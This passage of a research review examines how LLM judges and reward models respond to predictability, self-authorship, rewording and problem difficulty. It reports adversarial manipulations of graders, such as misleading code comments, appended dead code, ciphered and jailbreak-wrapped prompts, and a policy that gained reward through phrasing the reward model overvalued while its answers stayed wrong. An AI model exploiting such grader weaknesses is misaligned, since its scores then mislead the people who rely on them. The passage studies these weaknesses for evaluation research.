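The perplexity of a bare option partly measures its phrasing, since a judge might word the same answer quite differently. The researchers therefore had the judge answer each question in its own words, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite both options in that style. They calculated perplexity only over the tokens that carried the answer, so the measure reflects unusual content more than unusual wording.

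The correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 mentioned in the previous section is for M-Prometheus 14B, a model trained to judge text in many languages. At that strength, perplexity explains roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding the language of the options to the regression explained more of the variation, with a much larger gain for Yoruba than for Chinese. Some of that language effect may come from errors in the perplexities. If perplexity is a noisy measure of predictability, the regression corrects too little for predictability, and some of the remaining effect can appear as an effect of language.

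Even the correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 isn't clear evidence of bias. A judge that has learned the capital of Australia will assign "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney" and choose it. On a question whose answer it hasn't learned, it may assign both options about the same probability and choose more or less at random. Its preference for the correct option would then rise with that option's probability across questions, because it has learned some answers and not others. A better analysis would use only the questions where the judge assigns the wrong option a higher probability, and count how often it still chooses the right one.

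### Reward models and model-specific style

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts, written by 24 language models. They measured each answer's log-likelihood per byte of text, because different models divide text into different tokens. If s_m is that value under language model m, their measure is

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \ne m}\; s_p(y \mid x)$$

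where p runs over nine other language models. If an answer scores −0.5 under Qwen and the median of the others is −0.6, its relative likelihood under Qwen is 0.1. It sounds a little more like Qwen than like the rest.

The subtraction also removes predictability that all the models share. A bland answer that scores −0.3 under every model gets a relative likelihood of zero, as does a strange one that scores −1.5 under every model. A reward model that strongly favored bland answers could therefore have correlations near zero on this measure. The average absolute correlation of about 0.1 shows that reward models are usually only weakly sensitive to any one model's style, but they may still be sensitive to the likelihood that all the models share.

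The average also hides some larger correlations:

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.12 |
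| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that were relatively likely under Qwen2.5 7B, but none did so for answers that were relatively likely under a much smaller model in the same family. The reward models could be responding to quality, since answers that are relatively likely under the more capable model may be better. Fein and colleagues didn't control for quality in this analysis, so the correlations can't show whether this is the reason.

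The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models share a training pipeline, but one is built on Llama and the other on Qwen. If each had inherited a preference for its base model's style, it should favor answers in that style more than the other model does. Instead, their correlations are almost the same. The training data, or real differences in quality, seem to matter more here than the base model, unlike in the experiments on words such as "freedom" and "love".

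Christian and colleagues studied something closer to general predictability and found that reward models overvalue frequent words. But the reward models did not simply rank words by how likely a language model was to say them. Among one-word answers for the greatest thing ever, one small reward model built on Gemma scored "felicity" at 4.47 and lowercase "love" at 4.34. It also scored "sonder", a word coined in the 2010s, above "wonder". In fine-tuned language models, common openings such as "The" and "A" had the highest probabilities.

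### Following judges through training

If preference training teaches models to favor familiar text, a judge should favor it more as training proceeds. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In both families, the base model is first trained to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then goes through direct preference optimization (DPO). OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

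The seven models wrote 1,389 usable stories in response to ten prompts, such as a request for a very short story about the last phone call ever made. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured each story's surprise, which is its negative log-likelihood per token. At first they scored the stories without their prompts, which made very short ones look extremely unpredictable. One OLMo-2 story, the single word "Silence", scored 6.2 nats per token. This is the length effect that Janga and Zhan found. Nik Khah and Bahreini fixed it by putting the prompt before each story and averaging over only the story's tokens.

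Training made the writing more predictable. Stories from the trained versions of OLMo-2 were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising than stories from its base model, as measured by the other family's base model. For Zephyr, surprise fell by 24% to 25%.

Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models often can't follow instructions, so the prompt ended just before the letter of the better story, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged over both orders and fitted

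$$p_x = a + b\,(\text{surprise}_x - \text{surprise}_y) + c\,(\log \text{length}_x - \log \text{length}_y)$$

where p_x is the probability that the judge picks story x over story y. A negative b means that it prefers the more predictable story. The table gives b for the question of which story is better. It also shows the results of a competence check, in which the judge had to choose between a story and the same words in random order.

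| Judge | Slope b (95% interval) | Picks intact story as "better" | Picks intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 (−0.12 to −0.01) | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 (−0.11 to 0.01) | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 (−0.16 to 0.03) | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 (−0.18 to 0.03) | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 0.024 (−0.01 to 0.06) | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | 0.023 (−0.02 to 0.08) | 88% | 13% |
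| Zephyr DPO | 0.076 (−0.03 to 0.20) | 98% | 40% |

The OLMo-2 judges slightly favored predictable stories, but the base model already did so before post-training. At the average difference between paired stories, 0.40 nats per token, the base model favored the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points. This preference had grown by only half a point by the final stage of post-training. Zephyr's judges favored the less predictable stories, if they had a preference at all.

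With only ten prompts, the experiment could have missed a small change. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated one-sided 95% upper limits on how much the preference for predictable stories could have grown. The largest limit was 2.7 points for an average pair and 5.5 points for a pair at the 95th percentile of difference in surprise. The data rule out a large increase, but not a doubling of the OLMo-2 base model's small preference.

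A judge that measured only likelihood would easily pass the competence check, because scrambled words are extremely improbable. On a harder check, the judges were only 50% to 70% accurate at telling when a story had been written for a different prompt. When the instructions used the word "creative", most of the trained judges defaulted to "A" in both orders, and Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think the model was treating "creative" as "unusual", which is the opposite of a bias toward predictable text.

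A bigger difficulty is that every pair contained stories from two different stages of training. Later stages write more predictably, but they may also write better, and the slope could reflect either difference. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the regression, some of the OLMo-2 slopes changed sign. They therefore make no claim about which direction the judges favor and report only that they didn't detect the predicted growth. If later stories are better, though, quality alone should have led judges to favor the predictable ones, which makes slopes near zero harder to reconcile with a strong preference for predictability.

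They then tried to build pairs that differed in predictability but not in quality, using Zephyr's final model as the writer. Asking it for a story that it would write with less than 10% probability didn't make the stories less predictable. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made them less predictable by 0.77 nats per token, but some were incoherent. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", yet the river is also missing from the map. Picking the less predictable of two ordinary stories gave a much smaller difference, and two of the four that the researchers read had serious breaks in logic.

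The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. They did not show these pairs to a judge, because a judge that made the same choices might have been right.

### Current frontier judges

Research on newer judges mostly asks whether they favor their own answers or those of related models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* comes closest to a test of correctness, because programs determine the right verdicts. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, judges had to say whether code would pass each of 5,685 tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But it was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

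Shared mistakes, rather than favoritism, could explain much of the factor of 20. GPT-5's failed programs contain errors that it missed while writing them, and it will probably miss many of the same errors while judging. Other models' failures include errors that GPT-5 would never make and can easily spot. Whatever the cause, the judge is accepting its own fluent wrong answers, which is one half of an inversion. The study doesn't test the other half, whether the judge also rejects correct answers that it would rarely write.

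Results for other frontier judges vary with the method. By the *PRIMEAPE* measure described in the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4 favored Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points and GPT-5 favored GPT-4o-mini by 5.3. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated AI agents on a seven-point scale. Relative to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 favored Claude agents over others by 0.75 points, though the two judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

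Self-preference can change sign within one study depending on whether it is measured by rank or by score. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers eight judges of medical answers, Claude Sonnet 5 showed a self-preference of 0.65 by rank but −0.09 by score, and Claude Opus 5 showed 0.97 by rank but 0.02 by score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 rated their own selections higher than others'. However, most of the other judges also gave high scores to selections by strong models, which fits the study's finding of no significant self-preference on average.

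None of these results for closed frontier models includes the judge's own likelihoods. A judge may favor answers from related models because they are predictable, because it makes the same mistakes as those models, or because it has the same preferences. Self-preference alone can't distinguish these explanations. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that an LLM judge strongly favored AI-written stories over human ones, while human raters did not. AI stories are probably more predictable, but they also differ from human stories in many other ways.

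### Why the results differ

The two studies appear to conflict partly because they measured different things. Awuni and colleagues measured how strongly finished judges respond to likelihood, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured whether training strengthened that response. Both results would be correct if a judge acquired a mild preference for predictable text in pretraining and kept it unchanged, which could happen. The effect sizes are also fairly close. One standard deviation of likelihood corresponds to about 3.6 points in the first study, and an average difference in likelihood corresponds to about 2.3 points for the OLMo-2 base model in the second.

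The tasks also differ, since a predictable chat reply is often the clear, conventional answer a user wants, while readers of fiction may value some surprise. The stories also came from stages of a single model family, so they probably differ less than chat replies from unrelated models. Judge size is a less convincing explanation. Awuni and colleagues' smaller judges favored their own families by 4.6 points and the larger ones by 6.7, but the smaller judges reached 6.6 when run at full numerical precision on a subset of the prompts.

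Controlling for quality probably matters most. Wataoka and colleagues relied on single human votes, Awuni and colleagues relied on family-wide ratings, and Fein and colleagues had no quality control in their likelihood analysis. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to match quality directly but couldn't with the stories they had. These designs can't show whether a preference for predictable answers is justified.

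They also can't show whether likelihood would overturn a correct verdict, because that depends on how strongly the judge responds to correctness. Suppose Awuni and colleagues' coefficient of 0.144 were entirely causal and applied to math problems. If a judge picks the right answer 88% of the time when both answers are equally predictable, the log-odds in favor of the right answer are 2. The wrong answer would have to be about 14 standard deviations more predictable to be chosen equally often, which will practically never happen. On harder problems, where the same judge is right only 55% of the time, the log-odds are 0.2 and a difference of 1.4 standard deviations is enough. A weak preference for predictable text could therefore decide the outcome on problems where the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, even if it is harmless on ordinary problems.

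## Does rewording a correct proof or program change its score?

The studies in the previous section compared answers that differed in many ways. A cleaner method is to take one correct answer, change only its wording, and score both versions. If the tester has verified that the new version is still correct, any change in score must be due to the wording.

That something need not be likelihood. Suppose a rewording changes an answer's log-likelihood per token by Δℓ and some other feature, such as sentence length, by Δf. If the evaluator responds to both, the change in score is

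$$\Delta s = g\,\Delta \ell + h\,\Delta f$$

where g is the likelihood dependence and h is the response to the other feature. Say a tester rewrites Euclid's proof in long, contorted sentences, which lowers ℓ by 0.5, and the score falls by 0.3. An evaluator with a g of 0.6 and no interest in sentence length would do this. So would an evaluator with a g of zero that takes off 0.3 for long sentences. A second rewrite could separate them if its sentences were just as long but its words were so conventional that ℓ ended up 0.5 above the original. The first evaluator would then add 0.3, and the second would take off 0.3 again. Testers therefore have to measure likelihood before and after each rewording, and they need rewordings that move it in both directions.

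A language model usually does the rewording and may make the text more conventional, so it is risky to assume that a paraphrase will make an answer more unusual. In *Voice Under Revision*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories, and all three made the style more polished, with fewer contractions and less use of the first person.

The main rewording experiments on judges and reward models didn't measure likelihood before and after rewording. Similar experiments could adapt the design of *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026). It compares how often models fix the original and rewritten versions of over 1,000 bugs, then checks whether the drop in success is related to each model's negative log-likelihoods. It converts these values to percentile ranks within each model because their scales differ between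 models.

### Reward models under 28 kinds of change

reWordBench, which Wu and colleagues released in March 2025, is the broadest of these experiments. They tested ten highly ranked open reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven output a score, and three are language models that pick the better of two answers. The measure is how often the model still prefers the better of two answers after the text changes.

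Some of the changes use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks, a random web address or an empty phrase like "and true is true". Others imitate the noise in real inputs with paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, typos, missing words, or letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. The rest target code, math or safety. The changes that imitate noise don't always preserve the meaning. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, converting "Dolphin and shark" to speech and back to text produces "Dolphin in Shark".

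These are the accuracies of four of the models, in percent, before and after eight of the changes:

| Change | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 27B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
| Typos from neighboring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
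| Shortened code | 93 → 91 | 96 → 94 | 80 → 62 | 99 → 96 |
| Math answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" on correct code, "# good" on wrong code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |
| The other answer's code added at the end | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 80 → 49 | 99 → 49 |

None of the natural changes took these four models below the 50% that guessing would give, but the adversarial ones often did. Misleading comments put eight of the ten models below 50%, and adding the other answer's code did the same to seven. Some changes to the prompt were just as damaging. One 8-billion-parameter model fell from 92% to 19% when the prompt was written in a simple cipher, and a 70-billion-parameter judge fell from 91% to 8% on safety questions when a jailbreak surrounded the prompt.

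The added code comes after a return statement, so it never runs. Both answers contain the same two pieces of code in opposite orders, so their likelihoods should be similar. Yet about 85% of the time, Skywork 8B gave the higher score to the answer that began with the wrong code and ended with the right code. Its scores seem to have depended on how an answer ends rather than on how predictable it is.

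The typo results are also hard to explain if scores simply depend on likelihood. Misspelling 30% of the words must make a text much less predictable than a fluent paraphrase does, but the typos reduced accuracy less for three of these four models. This isn't decisive, because Wu and colleagues changed both answers. If both became less probable by the same amount, an evaluator that depended on likelihood would lower both scores and keep the ranking. Scores can therefore change even when the ranking doesn't, and Wu and colleagues found that some changes with little effect on accuracy still moved the scores a lot.

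There is little evidence about rewording proofs. The list of changes excludes math and code from paraphrasing, although a later training experiment shows a 4.9-point drop from paraphrasing in its reasoning category. The closest result is from the format swap, which mainly concerns where the final answer appears, not how the argument is worded.

### Training a reward model to ignore wording

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. If s is the human rating, the loss for each answer is

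$$\left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

with α set to 10. The first term pulls the score toward the rating, and the second penalizes any gap between the two wordings. If people rated an answer 4 and the model gives it 4 but gives the paraphrase 3, the first term is 0 and the second is 10. Without the first term, the model could reduce the loss to zero by giving everything the same score.

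| Type of prompt | Ordinary training: original → changed | Paraphrase penalty: original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The drop in chat accuracy caused by changing the text shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. Of that 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points came from doing better on changed text and 3.1 from doing worse on the original text. On safety prompts, the model did worse on both, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original text.

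Still, the gains on chat and reasoning extended to kinds of change that were not in the training data. Adding the paraphrases as extra examples, with the same ratings as the originals, helped less. The penalty also made the model better at choosing answers. Each reward model picked the best of 64 samples, and these picks were used either directly as answers or as training data. A Llama judge preferred the results from the penalized model in up to 59% of comparisons.

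It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to rare wording. The paraphrases all came from one Llama model, so the penalty trained the reward model to ignore the difference between the original wording and Llama's. If Llama's versions were mostly more conventional, the reward model was trained on few correct answers in improbable words.

### Rephrasing the solutions of a trained policy

Rewording can also show what a generator has learned from a reward model. *Reward Under Attack*, by Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the whole. They trained a small language model on problems from AIME 2024, a math competition, using only the scores of Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. They used the reward model's score for the last step, which estimates the chance of success, as the score for the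 whole solution.

They then rephrased the trained model's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the mean reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of that gain.

However, almost none of the solutions were right (accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%), so this is mainly a test of fluent wrong answers. It shows that part of their high reward depended on their wording. The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it could come from features that rephrasing doesn't change, such as the number of steps or an elaborate but mistaken method, rather than from better reasoning.

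Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed their scores, with an average change of −0.02 for Skywork's larger, 7-billion-parameter model and −0.01 for one from Qwen. The contrast suggests that the trained generator had found phrasings that the reward model overvalued, although the difference in model size could explain some of it. If rephrasing lowers any solution's score by about 0.02, the share of the gain that depended on those phrasings would be closer to 38% than 43%.

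The drop from 0.641 to 0.472 could reflect the reward model's preference for predictable text or for certain stock phrases. Training makes any phrasing that the reward model scores highly more probable under the generator, whether or not the phrasing is common, so the generator's likelihoods can't be used to tell these explanations apart. That would require likelihoods from the reward model's own base model.

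### Programs with random variable names

Programs are better suited to this experiment, because a tester can change a great deal of the text without changing what it does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 2,000 programs that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests. Half were correct, and they covered five programming languages. After removing the existing comments, Moon and colleagues made six kinds of change:

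- a comment saying "correct code"
- a comment saying that an expert wrote the program
- a comment saying that a beginner wrote it
- comments that misdescribe what it does
- random strings of 24 letters in place of the variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses

Six LLM judges then reasoned about each program and said whether it was correct. The comments that misdescribed the program changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points, up or down. The average was 5.6 points for the beginner comment, 4.3 for the random names and 3.1 for the unused function.

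The random names come closest to the test described here, since they make a correct program look strange without making any claim about it. These are the results for Python:

| Judge | Correct programs accepted: original → renamed | Wrong programs accepted: original → renamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 87.3% | 36.9% → 44.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.2% → 43.0% | 7.3% → 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 84.3% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
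| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 73.0% | 19.3% → 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 50.0% | 16.5% → 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% → 19.0% | 5.3% → 7.2% |

All six judges accepted more programs after the renaming, both correct and incorrect. Across all the languages, renaming moved verdicts toward acceptance in 80% of cases. A judge that favored predictable text should have accepted fewer, because the new names are much harder to predict. If each of a name's 24 letters is chosen at random from the 52 capital and small letters, no model can give such names an average log probability above 24 × ln(1/52), or about −95. The log probability of an ordinary name such as "total" might be only a few nats below zero.

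The log-likelihood per token falls by less than this suggests, because a model can easily copy a name that has already appeared. In a long program that uses each name dozens of times, the average might hardly fall, so the tester would need to measure the change even here.

Moon and colleagues also varied the length of the names, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python. One-letter names made the judge slightly harsher. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and this effect grew with length. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge treats long names as a sign of sophistication. Long names might instead make the program harder to follow, so that the judge misses bugs, which would explain why, for five of the six judges, acceptance rose more for wrong programs than for correct ones.

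The judges were much more sensitive to claims about the code. Adding the comment "correct code" raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of correct Python programs from 49.0% to 83.3%, and of incorrect programs from 16.5% to 41.9%. Two words can't change the likelihood of a whole program by much, so the judge must have been responding to their meaning.

A reworded program can deserve a lower score. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades programs from 0 to 5 by how much work they need before release. Replacing descriptive names with single letters limits a program to a 4, even if it works perfectly. Moon and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only about correctness.

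### Code written by people

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine code rather than reworded versions of the same code. Eight LLMs judged functions written by people and by the same eight LLMs, and tests determined which functions were correct. For each judge and each source of code, the researchers subtracted the share of functions that passed the tests from the share the judge called correct.

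This coefficient averaged −0.37 over the eight judges for human-written Java and was positive for model-written Java. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code seems less natural to a language model than model-written code does, but they didn't measure the code's likelihood.

The change of sign is weaker evidence than it appears. The dataset included only problems where the human function passed its tests, so the coefficient for human code could never be above zero. A value of −0.37 means that the judges rejected 37% of those functions. A judge that ignored the code and accepted 63% of functions at random would also get −0.37 on the human functions, and it would get +0.37 on a set of model-written functions of which 26% passed.

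A fairer comparison uses only functions that passed. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge in the study, accepted 72% of all passing Java functions but only 53% of those that humans wrote. Since the 72% includes the human functions, it must have accepted more than 72% of the passing functions that models wrote, which is at least 19 points above its rate for the human ones.

Problem difficulty could still explain much of the gap. The human functions cover every problem, but the passing model functions cover only problems that a model could solve, and those are probably easier to judge too. Comparing human and model functions for the same problems would largely remove this difference.

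Crupi and colleagues also tested rewording on 332 correct functions that both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo had accepted. They made small changes that preserved the functions' behavior, such as turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or swapping two independent lines. GPT-4 Turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected about half.

Every function in this test was accepted at first, so the verdicts could only stay the same or get worse. An inconsistent judge would have rejected some of the functions on a second reading even if nothing had changed. The study doesn't report how often that happened, so the 21% and 36% are upper limits on the effect of the rewording.

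Weak judges may also fail to recognize that two programs do the same thing. *SCRBench* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 nano could tell if a modified program was equivalent to the original. The model classified 99.3% of the non-equivalent pairs correctly, but only 11.6% of the equivalent ones. A judge like this could reject a rewritten program because it can't follow the code, regardless of how probable the code is.

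### Likelihood or a taste for certain features

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much wording matters when likelihood alone determines the score. It covers multiple-choice tests in which a model's answer is the option it assigns the highest likelihood. Paraphrasing only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points. The four reward models in the table above dropped by 8 to 16 points under paraphrase, although likelihood isn't part of their scoring formula. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but drops that large probably come partly from paraphrases that damaged the meaning and partly from sensitivity to other features of the text.

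The largest effects in these experiments are the hardest to attribute to likelihood. They come from comments that endorse or criticize a program, and from code added after the end of an answer. The results from swapping math formats also suggest that the evaluators learned to treat the box around the correct answer as a cue. Razin and colleagues' implicit reward models also seem to have struggled with paraphrases because of specific tokens, not low probability.

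Two results fit likelihood dependence better, though both have other explanations: GPT-4 Turbo judged correct human code more harshly, and the trained policy's solutions lost reward when rephrased. The random variable names are the only case where the direction of the change in total likelihood is certain, and there the judges' scores changed in the opposite direction from what a bias toward predictable text would produce. These judges all date from early 2025 or before. A current model that can trace a renamed program correctly might be unaffected by the names, or it might show a small preference for predictable code that the older judges' confusion had hidden.

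## Are uncommon solutions and rare successes rejected more often?

An evaluator that tolerates unusual wording might still reject an unusual idea. Strange variable names don't change a program's algorithm, but Saidak's proof uses a different idea from Euclid's. There is very little direct evidence on whether evaluators reject unusual ideas more often. There is much more evidence on correct answers that are rare because the problem is hard, and evaluators reject a larger share of those.

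### Correct answers to hard problems

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and 14 open language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters both to answer problems and to judge the answers. The study used 2,347 math problems, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions and 901 problems that required reasoning about short texts or scientific questions.

Each model answered every problem 64 times. The share of its answers that were correct is its pass rate, and the average pass rate over all the models is the problem's difficulty score:

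$$d(x) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{G} \hat{p}_G(x)$$

A low score means the problem is hard. Zhou and colleagues used this score to divide the problems into four equal groups. For each problem, every model then judged eight answers from each model, four right and four wrong where the samples allowed. The judge had no reference answer and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

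As problems got harder, the judges accepted a smaller share of the correct answers in every model family and in all three subjects. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. The judges therefore seem to have become worse at recognizing correct answers to hard problems rather than simply stricter, since stricter judges would also have rejected more of the wrong answers.

The strength of the models that wrote the answers probably doesn't explain this. Strong models supply more of the correct answers to hard problems, and judges accept strong models' correct answers slightly more often, so acceptance should have risen on hard problems.

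The trend also survived several changes to the method. It appeared with the much larger Qwen3-235B and with two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. It appeared when the prompt told the judge to solve the problem first, and when it told the judge to check the answer step by step. Zhou and colleagues even replaced their difficulty score with one that needs no answer key. They sampled eight answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and measured how much they disagreed:

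$$\frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log 8}$$

where p_j is the share of the samples that gave answer j. This is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if all eight differ, and it is 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers. Acceptance of correct answers fell as disagreement rose.

To find out why, Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 correct answers from each difficulty group and examined GPT-4o's verdicts on them. Gupta and Joshi's review quotes rejection rates of 49.0% in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest, which appear to come from this analysis.

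That large difference doesn't show that GPT-4o rejects answers because they are improbable. When a problem's pass rate is low, correct answers are rare and the problem is also difficult to judge. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure the likelihood of each answer, so their results can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

One of their examples shows that a problem models rarely solve can have an ordinary solution. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. What is the probability that the bags end up with the same contents? After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same color, and the bags match only if he returns one of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. The models got this right in only 7.5% of attempts, but each step of the solution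 is the obvious one once a model has identified the matching pair.

### Judges that solve the problem themselves

A small Qwen model found the right answer to the puzzle, but GPT-4o rejected it because it differed from GPT-4o's own wrong answer. GPT-4o argued that Bob had to return the same ball that Alice had given him and claimed the probability was 1/5, although even that argument gives 1/6.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini look for this pattern in GPT-4o's explanations by checking whether GPT-4o had worked out any part of the solution itself and, if so, whether that part contained a mistake. GPT-4.1 mini found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems, though it may have missed some. If that share also holds for the hardest quarter, removing these rejections would lower the false-negative rate there from 49% to about 30%, still far above the rate on easy problems.

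A judge that compares each answer with its own can reject right answers and accept wrong ones on a large scale. Suppose a question has three options, the right one is A, and the judge believes it is B. The judge will reject every correct answer. If the wrong answers are split evenly between B and C, it will also accept half of those, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers) will be 25%. If 80% of the wrong answers are B, its balanced accuracy will be 10%. Zhou and colleagues found that their judges fell below 50% on the hard text-reasoning problems, and they attribute this to the judges comparing answers with their own.

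The judge in this example always prefers the popular wrong answer to the rare right one because it makes the same mistake as the generators, and it would do so however predictable the text was. Judges from a different model family should share fewer of the generators' mistakes. Consistent with this, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) reports that verification is particularly effective when the solver and the verifier come from different families.

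Strong generators make this problem worse because their mistakes are harder to spot. On math problems, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. On a problem about whether two random primes have an even sum, Llama 3.1 8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A judge can catch a contradiction like this without being able to solve the problem. Strong models more often make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which produces the fluent wrong answers needed for the test.

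### Right answers with bad reasoning

Some of the rejections may have been justified. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct if its final result matches the answer key, but their main prompt asks the judge to identify any mistakes in the response. A response can reach the right result by faulty reasoning or by luck.

Lucky guesses would produce the same trend even if the judge assessed reasoning perfectly. Suppose a model works out a three-option question properly 10% of the time and guesses otherwise. A third of its guesses are right, so 30% of all its answers are lucky guesses and 10% are correct through sound reasoning. A judge that rejected bad reasoning would therefore reject three-quarters of the correct answers. If the model worked out an easier question 90% of the time, the same judge would reject less than 4% of them.

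Another of Zhou and colleagues' examples looks like a mild case of this. The premises are that some mammals have teeth, platypuses have no teeth, platypuses are mammals, and humans have teeth. The question is whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The answer key gives "uncertain", since nothing in the premises rules out an animal being both a mammal and a reptile. Only 12.2% of attempts gave that answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave it, but Qwen2.5 72B rejected it on the grounds that the answer should be "no".

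Qwen was wrong according to the answer key. But Llama had also written that calling platypuses reptiles contradicts the premise that they are mammals, which is an argument for "no". A careful grader might have rejected the response because its reasoning didn't support its conclusion.

Luck matters less in math, where an answer can be any number, and the trend appears there too. But the 5,000 answers per group can't all have been math, because Zhou and colleagues drew them from 367,920 GPT-4o verdicts, of which math problems could have supplied at most 281,640. Some of the 49% are probably guesses on multiple-choice questions.

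### The same problem, with easy and hard-won answers

A fairer test of rarity would hold the problem fixed. Zhou and colleagues come close to this in a separate analysis limited to problems that every model solved at least once in 64 attempts. For each problem, they randomly selected one correct answer from each model, had all 15 judges assess each answer, and repeated this eight times.

Weak models rarely produce correct answers to problems that a strong model may solve almost every time. If judges rejected answers because they were rare for the generator, they should have rejected correct answers from weak models much more often, but they did so only slightly more often. Most judge-generator pairs had acceptance rates above 70%, and the rates approached 100% for the strongest generators. The small difference could easily come from weak models writing less clearly.

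This is the study's best evidence against a strong effect of rarity, but it leaves out the hardest problems, because the weakest models never solved them. Also, a weak model's one success may use the standard method, which is familiar to the judge, whereas the judge itself would rarely write Saidak's proof. To test cases like that proof, a researcher could take several correct answers to one problem, calculate how likely the judge would be to generate each, and compare its verdicts. The study's own answers would be suitable for this, since 14 of the 15 models have open weights.

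### Searches that discard every correct path

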